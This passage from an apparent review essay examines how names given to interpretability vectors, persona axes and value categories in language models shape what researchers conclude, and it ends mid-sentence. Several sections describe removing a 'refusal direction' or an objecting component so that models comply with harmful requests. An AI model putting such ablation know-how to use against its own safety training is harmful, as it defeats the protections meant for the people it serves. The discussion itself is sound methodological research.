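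However, the researchers had used the human ratings to help make the vectors. To get cunning answers, for example, they told Qwen it was Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning". They chose the characters with the most extreme ratings on each scale. If people give the same characters high ratings for both "cunning" and "ambitious", those characters will contribute to both vectors and make them more alike. On 220 scales where they could compare methods, the match was 0.775 with characters and trait words but 0.635 with trait words alone. The lower figure is the fairer estimate, and it is still high.

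The largest component of the vectors included scales such as "ignorant" to "knowledgeable", "lazy" to "diligent" and "shallow" to "deep". Geng and colleagues interpret it as intellectual competence. They interpret the next component, which includes "cold" to "warm" and "cruel" to "kind", as social warmth. In the 1960s, psychologists found similar dimensions in people's impressions of one another. But "seriousness" would also suit the first component, particularly as it includes "small vocabulary" to "big vocabulary" and "exaggerating" to "factual". We can't choose between the two names based on the match with human judgments.

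### Correct names or inherited structure

The matches could mean that the names are right, or only that vectors made from human words inherit the relationships between those words.

One argument for the names is that wrongly named vectors would be unlikely to have so many of the expected relationships. If the "joyful" vector measured formality, it should be close to "precise" and "polite", not to "sunny" and "friendly". The vectors also work on texts unlike those used to make them. Geng and colleagues applied theirs to quotations from 256 characters they had not used to make the vectors. The resulting personality profiles had a median correlation of 0.33 with people's ratings across all the scales, and the correlation was positive for 95 percent of the characters. In Claude, some emotion vectors changed behaviour in ways that fit their names.

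The argument for inheritance from language is that almost any system that represents text well would give similar results. Stories about joy resemble stories about delight, so the model's average activity on them will be similar too, whether or not it uses either vector for anything else. Sofroniew and colleagues are not surprised to find valence and arousal in their own axes, and expect that a simple embedding of the stories, or even of the emotion words, might show the same structure. Geng and colleagues also conclude that the structure is "latent in language", and do not claim that Qwen uses it.

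A table of relationships can't establish the names on its own in any case. If a and b are two vectors, then

(−a) · (−b) = a · b

so reversing every vector leaves all the relationships unchanged. "Warm" would then point towards coldness and "kind" towards cruelty, and the match with the human table would be just as good. Only a test that connects the vectors to something outside the table, such as steering or new text, can rule this out.

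These readings are partly compatible, because a vector can correctly represent what "desperate" means in stories without representing anything about Claude's own situation. Three kinds of evidence would help show how far the name can be trusted beyond text about the trait.

The simplest check is to use a plain text embedding as a baseline. If it matched the human ratings as well as Claude or Qwen does, the models' match would be evidence only that they know how people use words.

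Researchers could also look at cases where someone's words and character differ. Geng and colleagues found that their vectors followed the words. Little John came out as cold and selfish on the vectors because his lines are blunt, while people rated him as a warm companion. This favours the inheritance reading, at least for vectors applied to dialogue.

The most informative test would be to make a vector without using the name. A researcher could compare Claude's activity on coding tasks that have become impossible with its activity on similar tasks that are going well, and check whether the difference points in the same direction as the "desperate" vector from the stories. Kocielnik and colleagues made this kind of comparison for risk-taking and found that the vectors from descriptions were nearly at right angles to the vectors from choices. Until someone does the same for emotions, the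 steering results are the best reason to think that a name like "desperate" helps predict what Claude will do. The trait vectors in Qwen have no such support yet.

### Refusal and harmfulness

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that removing a single direction from a model's activations could stop it refusing harmful requests. "The refusal direction" became a standard example of a concept with its own direction. The experiment is strong evidence that the direction matters for refusal, but it doesn't show whether the model no longer recognises that a request is harmful or recognises the harm and answers anyway.

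The usual examples could easily mix these up. Suppose recognising harm adds m to a model's activity and preparing to refuse adds r. Comparing harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless requests that it answers gives

(c + m + r) − c = m + r

which a researcher could equally well call "refusal" or "harmfulness". To isolate r, the researcher would have to compare harmful requests that the model refuses with harmful requests that it answers. To isolate m, both sets would have to consist of requests that the model refuses, including harmless ones that it refuses by mistake.

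Hiramatsu and colleagues found evidence of such a mixture in a vector they called "unsafe". They made it from the difference between highly unsafe and safe replies, so it should have made models more willing to help with harmful requests, but it did not in three of the four combinations of model and layer they tested. They then split the vector by subtracting individual examples from their closest counterparts in the other set and training a very small SAE, with 16 entries, on the differences. Some of the resulting directions made a model write about dangerous subjects, while others made it object that a request was illegal or unethical.

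When the researchers removed an objecting direction from the original vector, the models became more likely to comply. The effect was clear at the earlier of the two layers tested in each model, but small or absent at the later one. The "unsafe" vector therefore seems to have contained both harmful subject matter and resistance to it, which partly cancelled each other out. This supports separating harmfulness from refusal, but it doesn't prove that the models represent the two separately, because the method is designed to find separate parts.

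Splitting a steering vector also lets researchers find directions before naming them, as they do with SAE features. Hiramatsu and colleagues found the directions, steered with each one, and had a language model describe what had changed. A vector for medical text contained directions for cell biology, disease and treatment, and one for frequent use of the word "patients". In one layer of Qwen, the "unsafe" vector was narrowly about cyberattacks, which nobody could have guessed from its name or construction.

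The new names also need checking. The researchers kept only directions whose descriptions had predicted the effects of steering reasonably well. Randomly chosen differences between examples also improved under the same selection, so selection explains part of the advantage over the original vector.

### The Assistant Axis

An axis's name may describe only one of its two ends. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 characters and made a vector for each character. These vectors differed most along a direction that was similar in all three models. One end had roles such as "evaluator", "reviewer" and "consultant", and the model's ordinary activity as an assistant lay close to this end. The other end had characters such as "bard", "ghost" and "trickster".

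For their main experiments, Lu and colleagues replaced this component with a new vector, built to fit their interpretation of it. They subtracted the average activity over the characters from the average activity of the ordinary assistant, and called the result the Assistant Axis. Its cosine similarity to the original component was above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model. That is a close match for directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it still allows an angle of up to 45 degrees.

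The name has proved useful. Steering the models away from the assistant end made them more likely to claim to be someone else. Limiting how far their activity could move from that end cut harmful responses to role-playing prompts by nearly 60 percent, without lowering their scores on tests of ability.

But the far end of the axis has traits of its own, beyond the absence of an assistant. When Lu and colleagues steered the models away from the assistant end, Qwen tended to invent a human life, with a birthplace and years of experience, while Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma mystical and theatrical. The personality traits closest to the assistant end included "grounded" and "transparent", and those furthest from it included "enigmatic" and "dramatic". "Sobriety" or "plain speaking" might describe the axis nearly as well as "assistant" does.

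The researchers also added the axis to two base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants. These models began to describe themselves as therapists and consultants and mentioned religious purposes less often. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant grew out of helpful human characters already present in base models. "Helpful professional" would therefore be a better name for the axis in a base model.

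The main component probably also depends on the choice of characters. Claude Sonnet 4 helped draw up the list, which included many supernatural and poetic figures. A list of 275 office jobs would very likely have produced a different main component, just as Saucier's results changed with the selection of adjectives. In support of their interpretation, Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits and found a similar axis, from "calm" and "methodical" to "flippant" and "bitter". This result makes the axis less likely to be an accident of the list, but "composure" would also be a suitable name for it.

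The name affects how people interpret movement along the axis. Models moved away from the assistant end in philosophical conversations about AI and with distressed users, which Lu and colleagues call "persona drift". The phrase suggests a model gradually losing its character. However, the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in the next reply's position, and practical questions could bring a model back. Some of the "drift" may therefore be an ordinary change of tone as the subject changes. Position is also an imperfect guide to danger, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant but "demon" led to more harmful answers.

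*Many Are My Names* (2026) describes a similar vector but names both ends, calling it the "Assistant-Personas axis". Strengthening a feature can move a model's activity along this axis just because the two directions overlap, even if the feature has nothing to do with personas. The researchers added a control for this, using random features to estimate how much movement to expect from a given overlap. They could then tell whether a feature moved the model further than the overlap alone would explain.

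## How names shape what value studies find

Even when researchers name both ends of an axis, the names may not fit. In 1980 the psychologist Geert Hofstede published a comparison of national cultures, based on surveys of IBM employees in dozens of countries, and named one of its dimensions "masculinity". Employees in countries at the masculine end attached more importance to earnings, recognition, promotion and challenging work, while those in countries at the feminine end cared more about a good relationship with their manager, cooperation, job security and a pleasant place to live.

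Hofstede called one dimension "masculinity" because men and women in the survey differed consistently on it. Critics objected that the name presented a stereotype as a measurement. Someone who reads that Japan is very masculine and Sweden very feminine will probably infer something about equality between the sexes, which none of the dimension's survey items asked about. The consultancy that continues Hofstede's work now calls it "Motivation towards Achievement and Success". This removes the stereotype, but it makes Sweden's very low score look like a lack of ambition, when Swedish employees had only given more weight to other parts of a job.

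The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that researchers have given language models Hofstede's questionnaire, so a model can have a masculinity score too. Other researchers extract values from a model's conversations or ask models for their own value words. Names enter each method at a different point and affect the results in all three.

### Values extracted from conversations

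Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied a week of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They began with 700,000 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer required subjective judgement. To protect users' privacy, they had a Claude model read the conversations. They prompted it to look for user values the assistant endorsed, values the assistant promoted through its own choices, considerations the user had not raised, and values implied by redirecting a request. It had to summarise each value in one to four words or answer "none". The model found about four values in the average conversation and none in only 1.4 percent of conversations.

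This produced 3,307 different names, from "patient autonomy" to "filial piety". To arrange them in a hierarchy, the researchers turned the names into embeddings and used an algorithm to group those with similar meanings. A language model proposed names for broader groups and merged proposals that were too alike. The procedure then assigned each value to the broader name that suited it best, and the model rewrote the broader names to fit their members. Repeating this gave 266 groups, then 26, then 5. Finally, the researchers read every name and rewrote those they found unclear, wordy or inaccurate.

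A psychologist labels a factor after calculating the loadings, but here provisional names helped to decide which values belonged together. They may also have affected the number of groups. The researchers chose the five top categories in advance, and a formula made each level smaller than the one below by a factor of

(5 / 3,307)^(1/3) ≈ 0.115

This would give about 380 and 44 groups at the middle levels. The actual numbers were 266 and 26, probably because the model merged similar names.

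Six reviewers checked the extraction on a total of 80 conversations, and it matched their judgement in 98.8 percent of cases. They judged lists that Claude had already written, so the result shows that the values were plausible, but not that a person would have chosen the same ones.

### Moving one group

The top categories were Practical (31.4 percent of all value mentions), Epistemic (22.2), Social (21.4), Protective (13.9) and Personal (11.1). "Epistemic" means concerned with knowledge and reasoning. These shares depend on how the category boundaries are drawn, as an invented example with 100 mentions shows.

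| Group | Mentions | One sorting | Another sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25 | Epistemic | Epistemic |
| Reasoning | 15 | Epistemic | Epistemic |
| Honest feedback | 12 | Epistemic | Social |
| Kindness | 28 | Social | Social |
| Cooperation | 20 | Social | Social |

Epistemic leads by 52 to 48 in one sorting, and Social leads by 60 to 40 in the other. Both sortings are reasonable because honest feedback fits either category. But a newspaper could use the same replies to report that the assistant cares most about truth or that it cares most about people.

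In the real data, Epistemic is only 0.8 percentage points ahead of Social, so moving any group with more than 0.4 percent of the mentions from Epistemic to Social would reverse their order. "Transparency" could mean being clear about evidence or being open with other people. It appeared in 17.4 percent of conversations, or about 4.4 percent of all mentions, given four values per conversation.

Even the first-place ranking of Practical values may depend on how two values are classified. "Clarity" and "thoroughness" together make up about 7.7 percent of mentions, and both fit the description of either Practical or Epistemic values. If the study counted both as Practical, moving them to Epistemic would put Epistemic ahead by 29.9 to 23.7 percent. The claim that the two categories together make up over half of all mentions is safer because it doesn't depend on the boundary between them.

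Huang and colleagues also compare the values they found with the aims of Claude's training: to be helpful, honest and harmless. They match "accessibility" to helpfulness, "historical accuracy" to honesty and "elderly welfare" to harmlessness, and say this helps to establish that Claude generally behaves as intended. But they also find equivalents for all ten of psychologist Shalom Schwartz's basic human values, and for an older list of 36 by Milton Rokeach. With 3,307 names to choose from, they could find equivalents for almost any sensible list. Counting the mentions that fit none of the three training aims would be more informative.

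### Value, style or task

The most common value was "helpfulness", found in 23.4 percent of conversations, though it is unclear whether this is a value at all. Huang and colleagues illustrate their method with a public conversation in which a user asked a chatbot to shorten the title of an artificial dessert for an online shop. Their prompt extracted "helpfulness, efficiency, clarity, practical competence". These words mostly describe the task, since the user had asked for a short, readable title.

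A second prompt, which asked only for values that the assistant explicitly stated, returned "none" for the same conversation. With this prompt, "helpfulness" appeared in 2.5 percent of conversations across the whole sample, and "professionalism" fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent. "Thoroughness" became the most common value, at 4.0 percent. Part of the fall comes from another instruction in the second prompt, which told Claude to ignore the politeness and professionalism that people expect of any assistant, unless the assistant particularly emphasised them.

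The researchers considered leaving out ordinary helpfulness but decided that the picture would be incomplete without it. This fits their definition of a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response. They also found that helpfulness was among the values that varied least from task to task, and connected this with Schwartz's view that true values hold across situations. But helpfulness would be just as stable if the word only described the job, so we can't tell from its stability whether it is a true value.

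Conversations in which Claude gave up helping are better evidence. Claude strongly resisted the user in 3.0 percent of conversations, often expressing values such as "harm prevention" or "ethical boundaries". It explicitly stated a value in 91.4 percent of these, compared with 36.9 percent of conversations in which the user expressed no values. A name like "harm prevention" describes a choice Claude made against the user's wishes, unlike "helpfulness" in a shortened title.

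It can also be unclear whose value a name describes. When Claude writes a prayer on request, "religious devotion" shapes the text, but Huang and colleagues doubt that this is enough to say Claude holds the value. They called Claude 3 Opus more "values-laden" than two Sonnet models without raising the same doubt, partly because Opus strongly resisted users in 9.5 percent of conversations, against 3.0 and 2.1 percent for the others.

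People used Opus more for academic and creative writing, so the researchers compared the models on two matched types of task and concluded that the tendency persisted. Opus did express its most common values more often. But it strongly resisted in only 7.9 percent of creative-writing conversations, compared with 9.4 and 10.5 percent in the comparison samples. It never strongly resisted in software conversations. A reader who remembered only the phrase "values-laden" would probably expect Opus to refuse more often on the same task, but it didn't on either of these.

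### Asking models for their own words

An earlier method, ValueLex, tried to avoid human categories. In *Beyond Human Norms*, Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024) applied the lexical hypothesis to models, assuming that the values that matter most to models correspond to single words. They surveyed more than 30 models, varying the settings that control the randomness of a model's output to get 525 respondents. Each answered 15 prompts asking for the words that best described its values. The researchers reduced the 43,884 words in the answers to 197 different value words.

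Biedma and colleagues then used factor analysis to identify words that tended to appear in the same answers, and clustering to group words with similar meanings. They had GPT-4 name the groups, hoping to avoid subjective bias. The three main names were "Competence" (with words such as "accuracy" and "efficiency"), "Character" ("empathy" and "kindness"), and "Integrity". They concluded that language models have a structured but non-human value system.

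The lexical hypothesis is less plausible for models than for people, because people coined words like "generous" to describe one another, while models learned all their value words from human writing. An assistant that lists its values may also be presenting itself favorably, as a job applicant does. The names do not look especially non-human, since "Competence" and "Character" resemble competence and social warmth, the human dimensions that Geng and colleagues found in Qwen. Letting GPT-4 choose the names mostly replaces the researchers' biases with GPT-4's, which is a particular concern because GPT models were among the respondents.

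Biedma and colleagues next had the models complete 50 unfinished sentences, such as one about their greatest worry, and GPT-4 scored the completions on each dimension. The researchers had adapted the sentences to draw out the three dimensions they had already found, so the test was unlikely to reveal a fourth. The following year, the evaluation platform *Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025) adopted the three names GPT-4 had given to groups of words, along with their six subdivisions, as categories for evaluating other models, and called them "LLMs' Unique Value System".

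### Five factors from 693 respondents

In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) objected that direct questions give an incomplete picture of a model's values, and that changing the randomness settings does not make respondents differ enough. They instead collected value words mainly from text that models had written in answer to other questions, and added the ValueLex words. One language model split the text into short statements of opinion, and another named the values behind each statement. A filter then removed near-duplicates, keeping the more common name, which reduced the list from 1,183 values to 123.

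To vary the respondents, the researchers paired each of 33 models with each of 21 instructions, such as to answer as an assistant that desires an exciting life. Each of the 693 combinations answered 123 questions, and another model scored the answers for every value. Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, gave five factors. The researchers dropped values that did not load clearly, leaving 92.

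| Factor | Values kept | Highest loadings |
|---|---|---|
| Social Responsibility | 43 | Equity, empathy, teamwork |
| Risk-Taking | 24 | Challenge, boldness, adventure |
| Rule-Following | 15 | Realism, order, responsibility |
| Self-Competence | 6 | Confidence, impact, proactivity |
| Rationality | 4 | Objectivity, evidence-based, logic |

The Rule-Following factor contains 15 values, and the one called "Rule-Following" has the second-lowest loading, 0.445. "Law-Abiding Behavior" loads at 0.503, while "Realism" loads at 0.708 and "Prudence" at 0.676, so "Prudence" or "conscientiousness" would be a better name for the factor. The name matters because Ye and colleagues report that models scoring higher on this factor tend to be safer. A developer who trusted the name might try to make a model more obedient, even though the evidence is mostly about models that are careful and dependable.

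### Different groupings or different words

The five names could simply be other words for Competence, Character and Integrity. But the two studies sorted many of the same words differently.

| Value | Biedma and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Competence | Social Responsibility |
| Efficiency | Competence | Rule-Following |
| Empathy | Character | Social Responsibility |
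| Transparency | Integrity | Social Responsibility |
| Justice | Integrity | Social Responsibility |

Accuracy and efficiency are together in one column and apart in the other, so renaming the groups could not reconcile the columns. Most of the difference probably comes from what each study measured. ValueLex recorded which words models listed together, and a model may list "accuracy" beside "efficiency" because both belong in a description of a good assistant. Ye and colleagues measured which scores rose and fell together across respondents. Applying both methods to the same models and replies would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

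Ye and colleagues matched each ValueLex word to the most similar of Schwartz's values and found that the words appearing together mostly contradicted the relationships in Schwartz's theory. They count this against ValueLex. That is an odd standard for a method meant to find values peculiar to models, since there is no reason to expect such values to fit a theory about people.

The two systems also share a name, which is more misleading than using different ones. ValueLex has a subdivision called "Self-Competent", which includes words such as "accuracy", "completeness" and "knowledge". Ye and colleagues' "Self-Competence" factor consists of confidence, impact, proactivity, achievement, recognition and excellence, which is closer to ambition. Biedma and colleagues found that larger models put more emphasis on Competence, and Ye and colleagues found that Self-Competence goes with lower safety.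 A reader who combined the two results would conclude that larger models are less safe because they value competence more. This would be the jingle fallacy, because the first result is largely about accuracy and the second is about ambition.

### Schwartz's values under new names

The five factors may not be specific to models, because 19 of the 21 instructions used to vary the models came from a refined version of Schwartz's theory. Instructing a model to value excitement will probably raise its scores for challenge, boldness and adventure together, and a factor like Risk-Taking will then appear in any set of models that follow instructions.

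The correlations with Schwartz's values support this suspicion. Risk-Taking correlated at 0.595 with Self-Direction and 0.584 with Stimulation, but at −0.779 with Security and −0.715 with Conformity. This pattern closely matches the contrast Schwartz had already described between openness to change and conservation. Social Responsibility correlated at 0.645 with Benevolence, and Self-Competence at 0.655 with Achievement. Ye and colleagues deserve credit for publishing these figures, which let readers see how much the new system overlaps with Schwartz's.

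Rationality is the exception, as its highest correlation with any Schwartz value was 0.465. Ye and colleagues see this as a difference between models and people, and link it to models often being more rational. But a factor describes how respondents differ from one another, not how highly they score, so there would be no Rationality factor if every model were perfectly rational.

Their tests only modestly support the new system. It predicted which of two models was safer with 87 percent accuracy (with a margin of 9 points), against 81 percent (with a margin of 15) for a four-value version of Schwartz's system. On one measure of how well a factor model reproduces the data, it scored 0.68 against 0.56. A perfect score is 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. On another measure, where lower is better, it did slightly worse, at 0.12 against 0.10. The comparison also favored the new system,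 because the researchers had dropped values that did not fit its factors and then sorted the rest into Schwartz's categories by similarity of meaning.

Studies differ widely in how often they find models expressing values. Huang and colleagues found about four values per conversation. Ye and colleagues checked their list of 123 values against 512 real conversations and found an average of 47.6 in each. They present this as evidence that the list is comprehensive, but a detector that finds more than a third of the list in a typical conversation may count values too readily. The two studies used different kinds of conversations, but that can hardly explain a twelvefold difference.

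### Friends, stimulation and conformity

Many researchers use Schwartz's value categories instead of inventing their own. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* reports that these are the most widely used with models. Schwartz's theory arranges ten values in a circle. Neighbours such as Benevolence and Universalism tend to go together, while values on opposite sides, such as Stimulation and Security, tend to conflict. Using this list settles the names in advance, but someone still has to decide which answers count towards which value.

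Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents. The survey was not designed to measure Schwartz's ten values, so the researchers had five models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1, assign each question to one or more of those values, and kept the assignments that a majority of the models agreed on.

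One question asks how important friends are in the respondent's life. All five models assigned it to Stimulation and Conformity, and Zhang and colleagues describe this unanimity as a sign of high confidence. Yet in their table of definitions, they define Stimulation as excitement, novelty and challenge, and Conformity as restraint of actions that may upset or harm others. Benevolence, which they define as "preserving and enhancing the welfare of close others", seems a much better fit for a question about friends. Five models trained on similar text can easily make the same mistake.

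The assignment directly affects the scores. "Very important" counts as 1.00, "rather important" as 0.66, "not very important" as 0.33 and "not at all important" as 0, and a person's score for a value is the average over its questions. Suppose Stimulation had four questions, and a quiet person with a few close friends scored 0.33 on the other three. That person's score would be

(1.00 + 0.33 + 0.33 + 0.33) / 4 ≈ 0.50

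instead of 0.33, with the whole increase due to friendship. With more questions the distortion would be smaller. Several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, came out highest on Stimulation. One misplaced question can't account for all of that, but before concluding that these models love excitement, somebody should check what else counts as Stimulation.

Models usually sort values better than this. In *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025), 12 people checked a model's value labels for 120 moral dilemmas, half of them based on Schwartz's values, and agreed with more than 80 percent of the labels. The values were probably easier to recognise in the dilemmas than in a short survey question. An error in a survey question also recurs for every respondent, so a larger sample does not average it out.

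### Dynamic Challengers

Zhang and colleagues then sorted the human respondents into five clusters and gave each a name, such as "Curious Idealist" or "Driven Achiever". The text describes Driven Achievers as high in Power and Self-Direction, but the summary table lists their top three values as Universalism, Tradition and Conformity, which don't fit the name.

The cluster name "Dynamic Challenger" matters most for the study's conclusions, and many of the models are closest to that cluster. Its human members score high on Stimulation, Power and Self-Direction, and the researchers say that models resemble a human minority with an extreme orientation towards power. But GPT-4.1, one of the models matched to this cluster, ranked highest on Stimulation, Hedonism and Self-Direction. A model's nearest cluster may still be far away, and the model may not share all its features. The researchers also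 report that most models are further from every country they compared than any two countries are from each other.

The word "values" also shapes how the researchers interpret their opening experiment. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predicted which emoji belonged with a tweet, five times for each tweet. The models often repeated the same wrong answer, and the share of repeated answers exceeded the share of correct ones by 39 and 53 percentage points. The researchers call this "rigidity" and cite it as evidence that models have a stable inner core of values. But the models could just as easily have a mistaken belief about how people use emojis. The survey results do not depend on this experiment, but alone they would support the more modest claim that models answer survey questions in characteristic ways.

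### A circle in the model's activity

Finding Schwartz's structure inside models would be an argument for using his categories. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) collected 26,334 opening messages from real users and had models answer them. For each of the ten values, GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value, and the difference between the two groups' averages gave a vector. They report that the relationships among the vectors reproduce those in Schwartz's theory, and that vectors from English text also work in other languages.

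The sorting could produce some of this structure by itself. Let a and b be perpendicular directions of length 1, for kindness to friends and fairness to strangers. Suppose GPT-4o-mini confuses the two, so that a third of the answers it sorts under Benevolence are really about fairness to strangers, and a third of those under Universalism are really about kindness to friends. If the remaining answers contain neither, the vectors are

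Benevolence: ⅔a + ⅓b
Universalism: ⅓a + ⅔b

The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8, although the model represents the two things separately. GPT-4o-mini has very probably learned Schwartz's theory, and it could easily confuse neighbouring values more often than opposite ones. This confusion in the labels would then arrange the vectors in a circle. Han and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's sorting against human judges, but people may confuse the same neighbours. A more direct check would measure how often two values share answers and test whether their vectors are more alike than this overlap predicts.

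The study also shows that one name can cover two different directions. The researchers made two vectors for each value, one from ordinary answers and one from answers written under an instruction to prioritise that value, and the two overlapped only partly. The part found only in the instructed vector made models follow instructions more closely, even in translation and in jailbreaking (attempts to get round a model's safety training). A "Universalism" vector made from instructed answers is therefore partly a vector for following instructions.

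### Human questionnaires given to models

Han and colleagues tested their vectors partly with Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which each item describes a person and asks respondents how similar they are to that person. Most items make it obvious what they measure. For example, people without training in psychology can tell that a portrait of someone who wants to be rich concerns wealth, and a language model trained to give acceptable answers can identify this as well.

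*Large Language Model Psychometrics* reports that larger and more heavily aligned models generally score higher on socially desirable dimensions, and describes their profile as superficially coherent and prosocial. Better values would produce this pattern, but so would a better understanding of which answers people approve of. Kocielnik and colleagues, for example, changed how models described their own attitude to risk without changing how they played. So when a Universalism vector raises a model's Universalism score, we learn that "Universalism" means the same thing for the vector and the score, but not whether the model would treat strangers more fairly.

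The *Value Portrait* benchmark uses less obvious items, drawn from realistic exchanges between users and models. People rated how similar each item was to their own thoughts, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the same people's measured values. An item counts towards Benevolence if benevolent people tend to identify with it, whatever its wording suggests. Applying the same procedure to the question about friends would show whether people who value their friends are unusually fond of excitement.

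On this benchmark, 44 models prioritized Benevolence, Security and Self-Direction over Tradition, Power and Achievement. Zhang and colleagues found Stimulation and Achievement among the top three values of both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The studies tested different sets of models, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. But they also used different rules for assigning answers to the ten names, which a reader could not tell from the names alone. One weakness of the benchmark is that an item linked to Benevolence among people may not be linked to it among models.

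### Comparability or fit

The best argument for using human categories is that they allow comparison. If every laboratory invented its own dimensions, nobody could say whether one model was more benevolent than another, or than people are. Schwartz's values come with decades of research and data from many countries. Even the mistake about friends is easier to find because Benevolence has a public, familiar definition, whereas nobody outside the project could say what belongs under "Rule-Following".

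This argument depends on the questions working the same way for models and people. In the earlier factor model, x = λθ + ε, an answer x is equally informative about θ in two groups only if the loading λ is the same in both. (A constant difference in how the groups answer would also invalidate the comparison.) Psychologists call this requirement measurement invariance. Biedma and colleagues cite evidence that language models tend to agree with any statement they are given, which makes it hard to compare their scores with people's. If a model says friends are very important because most people would say so, its x is the same as a sociable person's but gives us much less information about θ.

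The argument for new categories is that the old ones may leave out what matters. Huang and colleagues note that few human frameworks include values like "logical coherence", which are prominent in Claude's conversations. They also doubt that a score for hedonism means much for a language model. Someone choosing a model to check legal documents would learn more from its attitude to evidence than its attitude to pleasure. Both points are reasonable, but they show only that the human lists are incomplete for this purpose. Adding a few values to Schwartz's ten might be enough.

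New names also make old traits look like discoveries. Risk-Taking sounds specific to AI, and a developer may not realise how closely it matches Schwartz's openness to change. A researcher who proposes a new dimension can make this mistake less likely by reporting its correlations with established ones, as Ye and colleagues did. If a correlation is very high, the old name is usually better because readers can then draw on existing research about the trait. Of the five dimensions, Rationality has the strongest case for a new name, though it is based on only four values and nobody has yet shown that it predicts anything Schwartz's values don't.

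## How a name alone changes judgement, and ways of labelling that limit it

A developer who reads that a model scores low on Rationality sees both the word and the four values it labels, so it is hard to tell how much of the developer's reaction is due to the word. Psychologists have isolated the effect of a name by giving all participants the same information but only half of them a name for it.

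### The same explanation with a name added

In *The explanatory effect of a label*, Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) had 160 people each read one of four short stories about someone behaving oddly. In one story, Randy takes an expensive painting from his office after a co-worker jokes that he should. Half of the readers learned that Randy had a tendency to imitate other people and obey commands. The other half learned that he had "Depathapy", a tendency to imitate other people and obey commands. The researchers made up the word, so it added no facts about Randy.

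Readers found the explanation more satisfying when it included the name (4.40 against 3.40 on a scale from 1 to 7). With the name, they also blamed the person in the story less (4.55 against 5.40), thought that someone else with the tendency was more likely to act the same way (5.31 against 4.29), and agreed more strongly that everyone who had it shared a cause (4.21 against 3.73).

A second experiment tested whether the name raised satisfaction only by signalling that the tendency was a proper condition. Both versions called it a condition, and the name still raised satisfaction from 3.58 to 4.39. In a third experiment, both versions said that the condition causes the tendency, and the name no longer made a significant difference. (The paper's table gives 4.08 with the name and 3.74 without it, but the second figure is probably a misprint, because the reported test results fit only if it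 was about 4.34.) Giffin and colleagues conclude that people infer a hidden cause from a name, and that this inference makes the explanation satisfying. If they are right, people can begin to reify a tendency because of a single made-up word.

*The Explanatory Effect of a Label* (2022), a replication with 314 people in Russia, again found that the name made explanations more satisfying and reduced blame. But the name did not make people more likely to believe in a common cause. The researchers suggest that "Depathapy" sounds like an illness, and that readers then apply what they know about illnesses. They also had 133 students read the stories and answer from memory a week later. The students tended to forget the made-up word and write "disease" or "kleptomania" instead. Those who had seen the name still assigned less blame, but the difference in satisfaction was no longer significant.

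The two explanations have different consequences for a "deception feature". If any name suggests a hidden cause, readers will take the feature for a real mechanism whatever it is called. If the effect comes from the word's associations, readers will apply what they know about liars to the feature, and a more neutral word would help.

### Names in common use

In 2018 Babak Hemmatian and Steven Sloman reported that people find a circular explanation better when they believe its label is in common use. *What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value* (Hemmatian, Chan and Sloman, 2020) extended this to medical diagnoses. In one story, a psychiatrist asks two colleagues why a patient has unfounded worries about parasites, and one answers, "Because he has perreptophobia." Some readers learned that mental health experts already accepted this name, while others learned that the colleagues had just invented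 it. All learned that nothing else was known about perreptophobia. Readers still thought the name answered the question better when experts accepted it.

In a second experiment, Hemmatian and colleagues told some readers that a patient's symptoms occurred together by accident. These readers were still more inclined to believe in a common cause when the name was widely used. Mental health professionals rated all the empty explanations poorly but also preferred widely used names. When the researchers drew attention to what they were varying, this preference disappeared among professionals but not among laypeople. The result for professionals was only just significant (p = 0.039), so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on expertise and a warning to remove the effect.

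Judgements of an explanation can also depend on who uses its label. Molnar and Sloman (2025), in *Label Entrenchment Heuristic in Political Communities*, found that American partisans rated a circular explanation as more informative when either party used its label than when neither did, and as more persuasive when their own party used it. AI safety researchers could likewise find a term more credible because it is standard in their field.

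This habit is often reasonable, because a disease usually gets an accepted name after doctors have compared many cases, so the name is a sign that somebody knows more about it. But an automatic label on a public website may look just as established even if a language model wrote it after reading twenty passages and nobody has checked it.

### A label-swap experiment

No published experiment seems to have changed only the label on an SAE feature and measured what readers concluded. The nearest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who watched three experts check features and their automatic labels. One expert read the labels before the passages. For a feature labelled "missing", this expert looked for that idea, found few matches and marked the label as inadequate. The expert reversed the decision after looking more closely and seeing that the passages expressed the idea in other words,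 such as "citation omitted". The same thing happened with two more features. The other two experts studied the passages first and made no such reversals, but three people are too few to show that the reading order caused the difference.

A proper experiment on the effect of a name would be fairly easy to run. Researchers would choose a feature that is active on passages about bluffs, disguises and feints, and prepare a record of it with passages from the whole range of activation strengths. Every reader would see the same record, but a third would see it labelled "deception", a third "bluffs, disguises and feints" and a third "feature 4172". The readers would then predict which new passages will activate the feature and whether suppressing it will make the model more truthful, and judge whether the model is lying when the feature is active in its own answers.

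The researchers should test the feature beforehand so that they know the right answers. Otherwise they could show that the labels led to different conclusions but not which label misled people. People who see the label "deception" might well be better than people who see only a number at predicting which passages activate the feature, but worse at predicting the effect of suppressing it. That would be a reason to use the word for searching but not for planning an intervention.

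A standard rule says that each group needs about 16/d² people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. The name in Giffin and colleagues' second experiment had an effect of about 0.42 standard deviations. An effect of that size would require

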